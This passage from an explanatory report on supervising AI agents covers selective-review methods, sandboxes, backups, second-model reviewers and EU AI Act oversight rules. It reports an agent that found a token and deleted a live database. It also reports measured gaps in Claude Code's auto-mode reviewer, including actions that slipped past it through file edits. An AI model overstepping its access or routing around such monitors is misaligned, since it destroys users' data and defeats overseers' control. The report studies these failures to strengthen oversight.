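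Testing on separate cases matters because a cutoff can suit the first half of the cases by luck. With a margin of five percentage points in the third step, 95% of the chosen policies qualified, compared with 46% without it.

Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI tried READY on one workflow, a clinical audit. Sixteen systems each answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems could answer "yes", "no", "missing data" or "medically ambiguous". The table gives some of the results for a target of 76%.

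| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% (didn't qualify) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review and was still slightly less reliable. GPT-5.4's stated confidence was worse than Sonnet 5's at separating right answers from wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 without review were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 failed because the lower end of its confidence interval was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and none gave a cutoff that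 met the target with the required margin, so a person had to review every case.

Even the better flags were much weaker than the one in the invented example, where 30% of the tasks contained 80% of the errors. The half of the audits in which Sonnet 5 was less confident contained about 70% of its errors. With a flag that good, people would spend 83 hours reviewing 500 of the 1,000 tasks, and about 74 errors would still remain.

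The biggest weakness of the study is that nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. They also calculated how far this rate could fall before a policy stopped qualifying, which is arguably more useful. The minimum was 67.7% for Sonnet 5's policy and 80.5% for GPT-5.4's. A reviewer who always agreed with the agent wouldn't reach either level, because Sonnet 5 was right in only about 61% of the cases where it was less confident. When the researchers lowered the assumed rate to 80%, the average share of cases sent to a person, across all systems and targets, rose from 53% to 76%.

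The same assumption limits what READY can show about stricter targets. For a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people. This result follows largely from the method, so it isn't strong evidence against using agents for this work. The five-point margin raises the target to 90%, the same rate assumed for the reviewers, so only nearly full review could reach it.

The amount of review needed also depends on what counts as success. In 22% of the runs, the agent made a serious mistake in how it reached its verdict, sometimes when the verdict was right. Counting those runs as failures raised the average share of cases needing review from 53% to 70%. It also narrowed the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 to about five points.

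READY needs hundreds of typical cases with known answers, and the result may no longer hold if the model or the mix of cases changes. The effort could be well worth it for a hospital group with thousands of audits a year. The shop's owner will move her records only once, so she has no use for a held-out half, but she can still decide in advance which records a person must see.

### Protections that need less attention

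Some measures prevent or limit damage even when nobody is watching.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Actions outside the job | Set-up time, and delays when the agent needs more access |
| Separate test environment | Damage to live data while the agent works | Building a realistic copy and keeping it current |
| Tested backups | Permanent loss of data | Storage and practice restores |
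| Staged or undoable actions | Mistakes that take full effect at once | Delay, and storage for old versions |
| Fixed workflow | Unplanned steps | Flexibility, since a person must handle unusual cases |
| Review by a second model | Many dangerous actions | Computing, and harmless actions blocked by mistake |

Narrow permissions are probably the best place to start, because they don't depend on anyone recognizing a mistake. On the website described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, an agent can only propose a list of edits, which software checks for the right format. It cannot publish a page or write to the live database. Zhu and Cai recommend widening an agent's permissions only when there is evidence that someone or something can detect its failures and recover from them safely.

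Harnesses can also confine an agent to a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox limits which folders commands can change and which servers they can contact. According to TrueFoundry, a company that sells related software, permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal tests, since the agent no longer has to ask about actions inside the sandbox. But a sandbox doesn't make those actions correct. Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and that it can damage project files it has permission to edit.

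A test environment protects live data only if the agent can't reach that data from inside it. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it found a token that gave it access to the live database. Backups have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, and someone has to practice restoring them. With one backup a day, a failure at a random time would destroy half a day's changes on average. Backups can't undo a sent email or a leaked password, so actions that send email or could expose a password need a delay or an approval before they happen.

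Staging gives people that time. The shop's agent could save its newsletter as a draft, or mark old records for deletion in a week. This only helps if somebody checks before the week is up, but one short check is much easier to arrange than constant watching. A fixed workflow, which was common among agents deployed in 2025, goes further by giving the agent fewer steps to choose.

A second model can judge actions that a simple rule can't, but its designers have to balance mistaken blocks against missed dangers. gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode. The reviewer's first stage alone missed 6.6% of the known cases of overstepping and wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls. Adding the second stage cut mistaken blocks to 0.4% but raised missed cases to 17%. If mistaken blocks were independent, a run of 150 tool calls would still have about a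 45% chance of at least one.

The results also depend on how clear the danger is. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Some of these actions never reached the reviewing model because the agent made its changes by editing files. The figure is a poor guide to everyday use, where most actions are less ambiguous, but it suggests that a company shouldn't rely on a second model alone when the limits of the agent's authority are unclear.

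Most of these measures limit the damage an agent can do but don't prevent its mistakes. The shop's owner would still have to work out for herself that two records belong to a couple, but she could spend her time on that question. She could give the agent read-only access to the old database, have it build the new one as a test copy, and keep both until she is satisfied. She would then need to read only the 60 pairs with a shared phone number, which would take an hour at a minute each, compared with 50 hours for all 3,000 records.

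### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on AI agents increasingly takes the same selective approach. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which sets priorities for AI safety research, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents lists ten principles, the last of which is human oversight. Under this principle, people should make decisions at set points that depend on the "risk, reversibility, and sensitivity" of an action, because they can't approve every step of a long run. They might approve single actions, monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use another AI system to help. They can relax the approvals as the agent proves reliable.

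This is sensible advice, and the companion report acknowledges the problem of approval fatigue. But it gives no figure for how reliable an agent must be before it is given more freedom. Judging an agent by its record is also risky if the people keeping that record miss errors. If an agent gets 20% of its tasks wrong and reviewers notice 60% of the errors, its record will show an error rate of 12%. Worse supervision therefore makes the agent look better, which leads people to relax approvals sooner. Planting known errors in the work would reveal that reviewers catch only 60%, and dividing 12% by 0.6 gives the true rate.

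The Singapore Consensus is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will legally require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. The shop's agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which Annex I covers. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish details of how companies can comply.

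The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The amount of oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. *Article 26* requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

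The Act requires people to oversee AI systems "effectively". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that this takes more than a person's presence, but that it is hard to set a threshold when nobody has established what is safe enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a practical standard by which oversight is effective if it makes harm rarer and less severe. To meet it, a company would have to show that results are better with the overseer than without.

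Giving a person authority over an agent does not guarantee effective supervision. Anthropic's paid testers could refuse every command, yet they approved 86% of the dangerous ones. Chatrath and colleagues also cite a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Those studies cover many kinds of AI and are older than today's agents, so the finding may not carry over to every agent, but it is still a good reason to measure how much an overseer helps instead of assuming that they do.

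Article 14 addresses one cause of failure by requiring that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. The division matters because a provider can add a warning to the screen, but the organization using the system decides how many cases a reviewer handles per hour, which may well make more difference.

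A stop button has limits too. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the ability to take over as proof of control, and no one could have reacted in time to stop the PocketOS deletion. The requirement that people can reverse a system's output is more promising for such cases, but only if it leads companies to keep backups and delay irreversible actions. The coming standards could also require companies to test their overseers with planted errors and report how many they catch. Regulators would still have to decide what catch rate is high enough, which would probably differ between a hospital and a recruitment agency.
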